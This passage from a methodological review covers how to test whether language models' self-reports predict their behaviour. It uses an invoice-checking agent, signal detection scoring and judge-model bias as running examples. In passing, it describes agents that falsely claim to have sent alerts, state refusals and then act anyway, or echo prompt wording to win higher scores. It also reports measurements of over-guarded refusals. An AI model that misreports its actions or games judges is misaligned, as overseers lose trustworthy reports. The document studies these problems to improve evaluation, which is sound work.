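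It is also debatable whether an agreeable persona should change a model's moral judgements, since an agreeable person might still disagree, but pleasantly. If the questionnaire and the task measure different things, a weak correlation between their results doesn't show that the model's self-description is wrong.

### Questions written for language models

Human personality traits may be a poor way to describe language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras used the answers to derive five traits on which the models differed consistently.

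He then collected 2,500 samples of behaviour by giving every model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A panel of three language models rated all the samples, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about which models had more of each trait. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
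|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlation, because they agreed reasonably well with the model judges' ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, where human ratings were the most reliable of the five but correlated slightly negatively with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

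Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-reports and human ratings. Noise in the ratings limits this correlation to roughly the square root of their reliability. The reliability was .31, so the maximum was about .56, and the observed correlation was 71% of that. But the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of .12). It may instead predict how much unnecessary material people notice.

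For responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with people. The difference was statistically significant (p = .042), but this was one uncorrected test on 25 models. The agreement with the judges remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. This may be because models learn similar ideas of a good assistant and apply them both to themselves and to others. If so, an experimenter who checks self-reports only against a model judge could find agreement where people would disagree, in addition to the judge's ordinary errors.

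Contreras compares models with each other, whereas a framing study compares one model under two prompts, and the two comparisons can produce different results. Suppose that under prompt A, one model rates its responsibility at 3 out of 7 and sends alerts about 40% of faulty invoices, while another rates itself at 5 and sends alerts about 20%. If prompt B raises both ratings by one point and both alert rates by 10 percentage points, the framing has changed both self-report and behaviour, even though the model with the higher rating still sends fewer alerts. A low correlation across models is therefore a reason not to substitute questionnaires for behavioural measurements, but it doesn't show that a framing can change questionnaire answers without changing behaviour.

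### Recommendations in matched situations

Both studies so far compared general statements with particular tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two much more closely. They rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as claims about the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes became a claim that the model recommends this to others. From 155 such claims they built 2,262 situational judgement tests, each checked by three people. In each test, a user describes a dilemma with two possible actions, one in line with the claim and one against it.

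The 25 models rated their agreement with the claims and also advised the imaginary users. All rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The study also covered empathy, emotion regulation and assertiveness. Across all four traits, a model's self-rating often failed to predict how it ranked against other models. To avoid dilemmas with an obvious right answer, Taubenfeld and colleagues limited this comparison to cases where fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do.

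The mismatch on impulsiveness is less conclusive than the failure to predict rankings. A rating of 3 out of 7 and a recommendation rate of 55% are on different scales, and a model could, without contradiction, endorse thinking before acting in most situations and still recommend the bolder choice in dilemmas designed to be finely balanced. The instructions also required the models to choose one action, so they couldn't recommend a compromise.

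These tests measure recommendations. In another scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland without checking her savings, and Grok 4 advised her to book it. That advice does not show whether Grok 4 would make the booking if it had her credit card. Similarly, an invoice checker might recommend that a clerk report a wrong total, but record the same invoice itself without an alert.

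### The case for specific questions

Several of the same researchers later argued that broad questionnaires had made self-reports look like worse predictors of behaviour than they are. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about .20, while stated intentions to perform that behaviour reach about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, perceived social pressure, sense of control and intention. For example, a broad item describes the respondent as cautious, while a specific one states an intention to flip cards carefully in this card game.

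The study tested 11 models on four tasks. Each task had two versions of the specific questionnaire, one for each of two opposite policies, such as independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. Each model answered both versions under 27 combinations of temperature (which sets how random the output is), random seed and system prompt, giving about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour. The task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation in one arm, and in a new session with the same settings in the other.

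In a shared session, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of .40 on the three tasks that involve deliberate choices. For the best Big Five trait on each of those tasks, the correlation was only .06 or .07. The table gives the results for the specific questions, and its last column shows how well each model's behaviour in one arm predicted its behaviour in the other.

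| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Behaviour across arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Running the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions eliminated the link between answers and behaviour for sycophancy but left most of it for honesty. For implicit bias, the link was strong but reversed, so models that stated a firmer intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this from research on people and count it as support for their theory, but a reversed link is more misleading than no link for anyone who takes the models' answers at face value. Across all tasks combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation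 when the sessions were separate. The largest Qwen model's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

### How a shared session can create agreement

A questionnaire about deferring to others brings up the idea of deferring. A model that reads it may agree with the policy and then follow it in the task, even if its answers have no influence on its behaviour. Let $Q$ be the version of the questionnaire, $S$ the self-report and $Y$ the behaviour. If $Q$ is the only thing that connects the other two, their correlation is

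$$r_{SY} = r_{QS} \times r_{QY}.$$

If the version correlates .7 with both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, the answers and the behaviour will correlate .49 with each other, which is close to the .47 for sycophancy. When the behaviour is measured in a separate session, it can't depend on a questionnaire the model hasn't seen, so $r_{QY}$ and the product containing it are both zero.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. Sycophantic behaviour in the shared session didn't predict sycophantic behaviour in the separate one, and in the largest Qwen model the two correlated at −.96. The self-reports stayed fairly stable (.59), so the behaviour must have changed when the questionnaire was absent. Kocielnik and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend separate sessions for tests meant to predict how a model behaves in use.

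The surviving link between self-reported honesty and behaviour is the best evidence that specific questions can measure something lasting. Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional because the two honesty policies weren't true opposites, which prevented one of their checks. They also tried to stabilise the models with 30 detailed personas. This made self-reports more consistent across sessions in most cases, but it didn't restore the link to behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked it, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

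Specific questions clearly predict behaviour better than broad ones when the questionnaire is in the model's context during the task. When it isn't, whether specific questions help depends on the task and the model, and Taubenfeld and colleagues' closely matched statements predicted behaviour poorly. Nobody has yet shown that specific questions predict behaviour under a responsibility framing.

In a framing study, a questionnaire given in the same session acts as a second framing. Suppose the alert rate is 20% under prompt A and 32% under prompt B. If every agent first answers ten questions about its responsibility for invoices, the rates might rise to 31% and 35%, because the agents under A have now read about responsibility. The difference between the prompts would shrink from 12 points to 4. Putting the questions after the task avoids this, but then the agent can read its own record and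 describe what it has just done. Running the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions avoids both problems.

### Responsibility after a joint decision

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured judgements of responsibility alongside repeated decisions. Their agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, searched for rewards at nine locations. Higher-numbered locations gave larger rewards but were closer to a predator, whose attacks took away points. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In these joint rounds, each agent chose a location privately, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. After every result, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner on a five-level scale.

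The agents moved towards each other's choices, as 764 people had in the same game. They also claimed slightly more credit for wins than blame for losses. The difference was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.081 in people. Okada and colleagues tested whether this bias was related to compromise, which they measured by estimating from each agent's choices how much weight it gave its partner's preference. People with more bias gave their partner's preference less weight (a correlation of −.25). In the agents the correlation was −.15, but it was indistinguishable from zero (−.04) when the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices.

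The agents' responsibility ratings were therefore a poor predictor of how far they would compromise. The evidence for this is limited, though. The agents chose an even split 74% of the time and never claimed the whole outcome, so their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with compromise. The control for distance may also have removed part of the effect, since partners who compromise tend to end up closer together. With the same control, the human correlation was −.13, and the difference between people and agents narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .063). The study also tested only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

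The study also didn't assign responsibility in the prompt, so it can't show how telling an agent that it is responsible would affect its behaviour. It asked for judgements about past outcomes, which is closest to Hart's liability sense of responsibility.

Okada and colleagues did vary a persona describing the agent's attitude to risk, and behaviour changed a great deal. When playing alone, agents with the "averse", "neutral" and "risky" personas chose average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2. By contrast, the self-regulation persona used by Han and colleagues had no reliable effect on risk-taking. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The risky persona included the statement that when a choice involves risk, "you lean toward the bolder option", which is close to an instruction for the task. A framing that states what the agent does may change its actions even when a description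 of its character alone doesn't.

Okada and colleagues named the personas after the behaviour they produced. The "averse" text told the agent to seek the highest average payoff and to lean neither bold nor cautious. The researchers dropped two texts that did recommend avoiding risk, because these kept every agent at the safest location in every round.

### Answer format and the software around the model

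A questionnaire usually offers fixed answers, while an agentic task lets the model write freely and work through several steps. If a framing raises scores on one but not the other, the cause could be the answer format or the agentic setting. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) separated these two factors in tests of bias, truthfulness and sycophancy. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by having it reason in stages or by adding a second copy of the model as a critic.

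In the main experiment, with six models and 62,808 scored responses, two scaffolds lowered the rate of safe answers by less than 1 percentage point. A third, called map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and then combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. But splitting the task usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and passing the options on to each part recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that delegation makes models less safe.

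Gringras then gave five models 220 matched pairs of questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended form, with and without map-reduce. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
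| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Within either format, adding the scaffold typically changed the result by less than 2 points, so the format mattered much more than the scaffold. The direction of the format's effect depended on the test. Many of the bias questions had no definite answer, and in the open-ended form models could explain that the passage didn't contain enough information. In the sycophancy test, multiple choice listed the flattering answer as an option.

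Open-ended questions raised safety scores, but losing the answer options under map-reduce lowered them. A likely reason is that the parts of the map-reduce task were open-ended but scoring still required one of the original options, which the model could not see while doing most of the work.

Averages also hide large differences between models. In the sycophancy test, the open-ended format raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.9. In a larger set of sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

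For the invoice checker, "Would you send an alert, yes or no?" and "What would you do with this invoice?" may therefore give different results even when the agent has no tools. An experimenter who compares a yes-or-no prediction with a full agentic task changes both the format and the setting. But Gringras's scaffolds had no external tools, so his results don't show what happens when a model can act.

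### What an agentic task adds

*More steps.* An alert requires the agent to open the order, notice the mismatch, decide to report it and use the tool correctly. Suppose the probabilities of these steps, each given the one before, are 80%, 75%, 50% and 90%. The alert rate is then

$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.90 = 27\%.$$

If a framing raises the probability of deciding to report by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, the alert rate rises by 11 points, to about 38%. The framing could also affect another step. If it makes the agent open 90% of the orders instead of 80%, alerts rise by about 3 points with no change in the decision. A question that shows the agent both documents would not measure this effect.

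The experimenter should log every step, but should be careful about comparing only the invoices where the agent noticed the fault. If framing B makes the agent notice subtler faults, those invoices will include harder cases under B than under A, and the comparison will no longer be randomised.

The alert tool may return an error, and the agent may then try again, give up or falsely report that it has alerted the supervisor. An attempted alert, a delivered alert and a claim to have sent one are different outcomes. A framing might make the agent more likely to keep trying after an error, and a questionnaire about a single decision would not measure this.

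*Opportunity to act.* An agent can send an alert only if it has a way to send one, and the list of tools affects what it considers. A tool named "report_fraud" suggests fraud to any agent that sees it. If the action condition includes this tool and the prediction condition never mentions it, the comparison confounds acting with being reminded of fraud.

*Dilution.* In a questionnaire, the framing comes just before the question. In a long task, dozens of invoices and tool results may separate the framing from the decision and weaken its effect. For example, the framing might raise the alert rate by 14 points on the first ten invoices but only 4 on the last ten. To measure this, the experimenter can put the faulty invoices in random positions and repeat the framing halfway through some runs. Okada and colleagues placed the persona at the start of every call to the model, so their agents never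 had to rely on a description given only once, many rounds earlier.

Simulated consequences can affect an agent's later decisions. If an alert leads to a message that a supplier has gone unpaid, the agent may hesitate over the next alert. Decisions within a run then depend on each other, and an early difference in behaviour between two prompts can grow or shrink. The experimenter could give both conditions the same fixed messages, or treat the whole run as one observation. The consequences also have to be believable, to limit evaluation awareness.

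These are mostly reasons to expect answers and actions to differ, but they don't show in which direction. None of the studies in this section measured the five separately.

### Crossing framing with outcome type

The experimenter can test for such a difference directly by using the same invoices for every outcome. Every faulty invoice appears under both prompts and in each of the following forms, always in a new session:

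1. *Recommendation:* the agent sees the invoice and the order and states whether a clerk should send an alert.
2. *Prediction:* it sees the same documents and states whether it would send an alert itself.
3. *One-step action:* it sees the same documents and either calls the alert tool or records the invoice.
4. *Full task:* it works through a batch of invoices with tools and has to open each order itself.

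Prediction and one-step action use the same documents, the same two options and the same descriptions, and differ only in whether the agent answers or acts. The full task adds more steps and a longer context. To measure the effect of answer format, the experimenter can ask for half of the recommendations and predictions as a choice between two options and half as free text.

General self-descriptions such as "I feel responsible" don't fit this scheme because they aren't about any particular invoice. They belong in a separate session as a manipulation check.

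Here are some invented results for a prompt that assigns responsibility to the finance team and one that assigns it to the agent:

| Outcome | Finance responsible | Agent responsible | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 88% | 90% | +2 |
| Prediction | 70% | 92% | +22 |
| One-step action | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| Full task | 30% | 33% | +3 |

For prediction and the full task, the interaction between framing and outcome type is

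$$(92 - 70) - (33 - 30) = 19 \text{ points.}$$

The framing changes what the agent predicts far more than what it does. Most of the gap, 14 points, appears as soon as the agent has to act, and the longer task accounts for the other 5. If the one-step effect had been 21 points, almost all of the gap would have come from the longer task, and the experimenter would check for unopened orders or dilution before concluding that the agent's answers don't reflect its behaviour.

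The small effect on recommendations needs a different explanation. A rate of 88% leaves little room for an increase, so the experimenter should include some less obvious faults and compare the effects in log-odds. All four forms should also include invoices without faults, to measure false alarms.

Answers and actions can have similar averages without agreeing on particular invoices. Suppose the agent predicts an alert for 50 of 100 faulty invoices and sends one for 50. If the two were unrelated, about 25 invoices would have both. An overlap of 45 would mean that the predictions are informative, but with an overlap of 26 they would be nearly useless, even though the overall rates match. The experimenter should repeat each invoice several times as both a question and a task and compare the rates for each invoice, because an agent that sends an alert on half of its runs will often seem to contradict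 a reasonable prediction.

It is safer to test fewer wordings in all four forms, or to choose at random which ones go on to the full task, than to test many wordings with predictions and only the most promising one with actions. Screening by predictions would save money, because the full task costs far more to run than the questions, but it would select the wording that the agent's answers echo most closely.

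## Scoring: better judgement or more caution

If an agent sends alerts about more faulty invoices under a responsibility framing, it may have become better at recognising faults, or it may just send alerts more readily. An agent that sent an alert about every invoice would catch every fault but be useless, because the supervisor would still have to check them all herself. Similarly, a model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just refuse more readily. To find out which has happened, the experimenter also needs to include sound invoices, where the agent should stay silent, and harmless requests, where the model should help.

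### Correct alarms and false alarms

An alert about a faulty invoice is a correct alarm, and an alert about a sound one is a false alarm. Let $H$ be the share of faulty invoices that lead to an alert and $F$ the share of sound ones that do. The discrimination index that Arslan used is then

$$J = H - F.$$

It is 1 for an agent that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that sends alerts equally often about both kinds of invoice.

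Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, has a different measure:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.05) = -1.645$. The theory also defines a criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, which measures how reluctant the agent is to send alerts at all. A higher $c$ means more reluctance.

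Here are invented results for prompts A and B:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on faulty invoices ($H$) | 40% | 60% |
| Alerts on sound invoices ($F$) | 5% | 25% |
| $J$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $d'$ | −0.253 + 1.645 = 1.39 | 0.253 + 0.674 = 0.93 |
| $c$ | 0.95 | 0.21 |

An experimenter who tested only faulty invoices would report a gain of 20 points under B. But the agent is no better at telling faulty invoices from sound ones when measured by $J$, and it is worse when measured by $d'$.

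### Why the two measures disagree

The two measures rest on different assumptions about how the agent decides. $J$ suits an agent that recognises 35% of faulty invoices and 35% of sound ones with certainty, and guesses about the rest. When guessing, it would say "faulty" 8% of the time under A and 38% under B. The extra "faulty" guesses under B raise $H$ and $F$ equally, so $J$ stays the same.

$d'$ is a suitable measure for an agent that finds every invoice suspicious to some degree and sends an alert when its suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound invoices and another, centred at a higher level, for faulty ones. Both curves have the same spread, and $d'$ is the distance between their peaks. If B had only lowered the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 25% would have come with a correct-alarm rate of 76%. The agent reached only 60%, so on these assumptions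 its judgement got worse.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the spreads are equal. If they are, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ at different thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which studied how well models distinguish their own correct answers from incorrect ones, found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. The line through the invented results for A and B has a slope of 0.52, so an agent at the bottom of that range could move from A to B just by lowering its threshold, with no loss of judgement.

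Two points aren't enough to settle this, but the experimenter could ask the agent to rate its suspicion of each invoice from 1 to 6 and calculate $H$ and $F$ at every possible cut-off, which gives a whole curve for each prompt. Small differences in $d'$ are also weak evidence. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to affect only the criterion moved $d'$ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

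The company can't tell from either measure which prompt to use. Suppose 20 of its next 1,000 invoices are faulty. The supervisor gets 8 correct alarms and 49 false ones under A, and 12 and 245 under B. B catches four more faults but raises 196 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a fault costs more than 49 times as much as a false alarm.

### What system prompts tend to change

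In a large test, system prompts mostly changed models' criterion for refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, at three levels of detail. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a correct alarm, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

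The criterion averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell in all 13 models. At a typical $d'$ of 2.4, that drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models more inclined to refuse, but $d'$ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 from the least to the most detailed). Switching the priority from answering to refusing affected $d'$ somewhat, but the direction varied between models.

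These prompts set safety priorities and didn't describe the model as responsible, so the result only suggests that a responsibility framing would have a similar effect. Arslan's results for GPT-4.1 Mini partly fit this pattern. Under the two less emphatic wordings, individual responsibility raised correct alarms by 5.2 and 4.1 points but hardly changed $J$, because false alarms rose too.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes $d'$ infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this with a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of alarms and 1 to the number of cases, but it makes $d'$ depend on sample size. With no false alarms on 40 sound invoices, $z(F)$ is −2.25, and with none on 400 it is −3.02, so $d'$ is 0.77 higher on the larger test. Experimenters should therefore use the same number of invoices under each prompt.

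### Matched faulty and sound cases

The sound cases have to resemble the faulty ones. *Presume Competence* checked routine tasks as well as gray-zone requests, but a model can often tell those apart from the topic alone. Similarly, if every faulty invoice in the test came from a small supplier, an agent could score well from supplier size alone, without checking any totals. Matched pairs like Arslan's prevent this because the two cases differ only in the fault.

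Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, went a step further in a test of whether models know when to act. They paired two tools with two situations, so that a humidifier was right for a very dry room and wrong for a dangerously wet one, and the reverse held for a dehumidifier. A model that knows what the tools do must still read the state of the room. The same design works for invoices:

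| | Order for 40 boxes | Order for 50 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice for 40 boxes | Sound | Faulty |
| Invoice for 50 boxes | Faulty | Sound |

Every document appears once in a sound case and once in a faulty one, so the agent must compare the two documents to get the right answer. An agent that only becomes more cautious will send more alerts in all four cells.

Dong and colleagues also show why $J$ should be reported with $H$ and $F$. On an existing test of when to use a tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is $(1 + J)/2$, so their values of $J$ were about 0.30 and 0.28. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

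### When any agent can raise the alarm

If several agents handle the same case, the experimenter may count a run as an alarm when any of them raises one, as Arslan did. If each of six agents raises an alarm independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one alarm is $1 - (1 - p)^6$. With invented rates:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, faulty case | 30% | 45% |
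| One agent, sound case | 2% | 5% |
| $J$ for one agent | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Any of six, faulty case | 88% | 97% |
| Any of six, sound case | 11% | 26% |
| $J$ for the run | 0.77 | 0.71 |

By this measure, each agent discriminates better under B, but the group does worse. The group's rate of correct alarms was already near its maximum and could hardly rise, while the false alarms of six agents add up. The group figure matters to a company that reacts to any alarm, but a claim about how responsibility affects an agent requires the individual figures. Those would also show whether one agent had started to raise all the alarms while the others raised none.

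### Scoring by another model

Alerts are easy to count, but an experimenter who wants to score the quality of an agent's explanation will probably use another model as a judge. The judge's mistakes can depend on the framing.

A judge model may see the framing itself. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) compared judges' ratings of the same answers to factual questions with and without earlier messages from other agents. Including messages that were all correct raised Mistral-7B's ratings, and including messages that were all wrong lowered them. For four other judges, including GPT-4o, the effects were reversed. The answers were identical, so these changes came from the judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a filename that suggested who had written a text shifted its scores slightly. A judge shown "you are responsible for your decisions" above an agent's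 reply could score the reply more harshly or more generously, and the experimenter can't assume which.

Hiding the prompt from the judge doesn't help if the agent repeats it in its reply. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply, so it could record that a model had respected the priority of its instructions only if the reply mentioned priority. Prompts about priority raised the share of replies with this label from 1.32% to 9.12%, the largest relative increase among the targeted behaviours. Some of that increase may come from models repeating the prompt's language, since Gupta and Tanwisuth concede that a model can claim to follow the right instructions without doing so. An invoice agent under prompt B might write "I take my responsibility to suppliers seriously" and get a better score for the same check.

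Judges may also favour longer answers, but this varies considerably between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs of answers in which one was padded. Three judges preferred the padded answer (bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44), Claude preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), verbosity had little effect when the judge had a detailed rubric. Experimenters should test the judge and rubric they use, because the choice can determine the result. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) reports that different judges led to opposite, statistically significant conclusions about the same responses.

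### Blinding the judge and checking its errors

Blinding means hiding from the judge which condition a reply came from. Guerra and colleagues compare it to clinical trials in which the people who assess patients don't know who got which treatment. The judge should still see the facts needed to score the reply. When Guerra and colleagues gave their judges the benchmark's answer, the judges scored known correct answers 4 or 5 out of 5 97.5% of the time, compared with only 73.3% without it. For invoices, the judge needs the invoice, the order and a list of the planted faults, but not the system prompt.

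The judge should also score each reply in a new session. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that earlier verdicts in the same conversation shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. If a judge scored all the replies to A in one session and all the replies to B in another, this shift could look like an effect of the framing.

The experimenter can deal with echoes by deleting sentences that repeat the framing, using the same rule for both conditions, and scoring the replies with and without them. A cruder test is to add "I take full responsibility for this invoice" to a random half of the replies under both prompts. If the addition raises the scores, the judge is rewarding the phrase. The experimenter can also ask the judge to guess the condition of each edited reply. If half the replies come from each prompt and the judge guesses right 80% of the time, the blinding has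 failed.

Humans need to check the judge's labels separately for each condition, because errors matter most when they differ between conditions. Suppose 30% of replies under both prompts identify the fault, and the judge marks 90% of those as correct. It also wrongly marks as correct 5% of the other replies under A and 15% under B, where the replies sound more conscientious. The judge would report 30.5% for A and 37.5% for B, a gap of 7 points where there is no real difference, even though its labels are right for 90% of all replies. If its error rates were the same under both prompts, it would only shrink a real effect. For example, with the 5% false-positive rate under both prompts, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.5. *RAW* (2026) makes a similar point about using a judge's labels to identify refusals, where the danger is error that correlates with the outcome.

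In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, three versions of the judge's instructions produced fairly consistent labels (a kappa of 0.747), but the judge's final labels matched those of one human rater on only 72 of 105 replies. Consistency across instructions is therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with people. Contreras found that judges agreed with models' self-descriptions where people didn't, which is another reason to include human raters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) had people review equal numbers of apparent refusals and non-refusals from every model and topic, without seeing the study's other scores. A framing study could do the same for every prompt.

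Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than its replies. *The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026) recorded tool-using agents' actions separately from their use of refusal language, and for several models the two didn't match. An invoice agent could write that it cannot approve an invoice and then record it anyway. The log shows whether an alert reached the supervisor and which invoice it named, so the main outcome can be scored without a judge. Someone still has to check the stated reason, because an agent that objects only to an invoice's font could by luck flag one with a wrong total.

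### Refusals, unreadable replies and unfinished runs

Some runs produce no usable result. The agent may refuse the task, reply in a form the software can't read or run out of time. Like the refusals in Bose's experiment, such runs may be more common in one condition, and dropping them can then create an effect. In this invented example, the agent checks 100 faulty invoices under each prompt:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
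|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 40 | 40 |
| Finished without an alert | 60 | 40 |
| Refused, unreadable or unfinished | 0 | 20 |
| Alert rate, all runs | 40% | 40% |
| Alert rate after dropping unusable runs | 40% | 50% |

The supervisor gets 40 alerts either way, but the experimenter who drops the unusable runs reports a gain of 10 points. Losing the same number of runs under A and B can also distort the comparison. If A lost ten runs that would have ended in an alert and B lost ten that wouldn't have, a true rate of 40% under both would be measured as 33% under A and 44% under B.

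*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording affects judges, therefore treats refusal as an outcome of the rewording and reports worst-case bounds. In the invoice example, B's rate would be 60% if all 20 unusable runs would otherwise have ended in an alert, and 40% if none would have, so the effect lies between 0 and 20 points. Temkit could not read 7.09% of replies, and similar bounds widened an estimated effect of −0.17 standard deviations to a range from −0.32 to −0.03. The effect remained negative across that range, but its size became very uncertain.

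A few refusals can remove a lot of data. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model without a persona refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items, which made five of its 15 personality profiles unusable. The runs with a strengthened persona had no refusals. Discarding a whole run for one failure has a similar effect. If each of six agents produces an unreadable reply 1% of the time, about 6% of runs are lost.

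Different kinds of failure also need separate counts. One set of 1,000 calls in *JudgeSense* produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting refusals as malformed would have given a formatting failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate excluding refusals was 22.4%. Automatic labels can be badly wrong. For one Gemini model in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 118 of 121 apparent refusals were serious answers that declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a phrase-matching rule wrongly flagged only four of 67 replies, but all four were about North Koreans, one of the groups being compared.

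To measure how many alerts the supervisor gets, the experimenter should include every run in the denominator and count a refusal as no alert. This rule is too generous on sound invoices, because an agent that crashed every time would have no false alarms. The experimenter should therefore report the share of alerts, completed checks without an alert, refusals, unreadable replies and unfinished runs for each prompt, separately for faulty and sound invoices. Retrying until a reply is readable doesn't solve the problem, because it still excludes the unreadable replies.

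An agent that takes responsibility seriously may open more documents and repeat more checks, as Wang and colleagues' agent did in the finance scenario until its time ran out. A strict time limit would then leave careful runs unfinished and their data missing, so the experimenter should rerun some of the unfinished cases under both prompts with a longer limit.

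## Sample size, statistical models and preregistration

After scoring every run, the experimenter must decide how many independent observations the scores represent. Every confidence interval depends on this number, which is easy to get wrong with language models because another thousand runs cost so little.

### What counts as one observation

If the invoice experimenter tests three wordings of both framings on 200 invoices, and runs each combination five times on each of two models, the experiment has 12,000 runs but only 200 invoices, six wordings and two models. The sample size could be any of these numbers, depending on the claim being tested.

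| Claim | What has to vary | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| This model sends more alerts about invoice 17 under text B than under text A | Runs | 5 per text |
| This model sends more alerts about invoices like these under text B than under text A | Invoices | 200 |
| Agency framings raise alerts in this model | Wordings | 3 per framing |
| Agency framings raise alerts in language models | Models | 2 |

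Lin warns against analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they were 1,000 participants. Runs in fresh sessions may be independent draws from the model's possible responses to one prompt, but they share the same parameters and training, so they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are.

Counting every answer as a separate observation is a mistake that is hard to spot in a finished paper. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this leaves the estimated effect unchanged and only narrows the interval around it. For one set of that paper's tests, it would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

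### A thousand requests with one prompt

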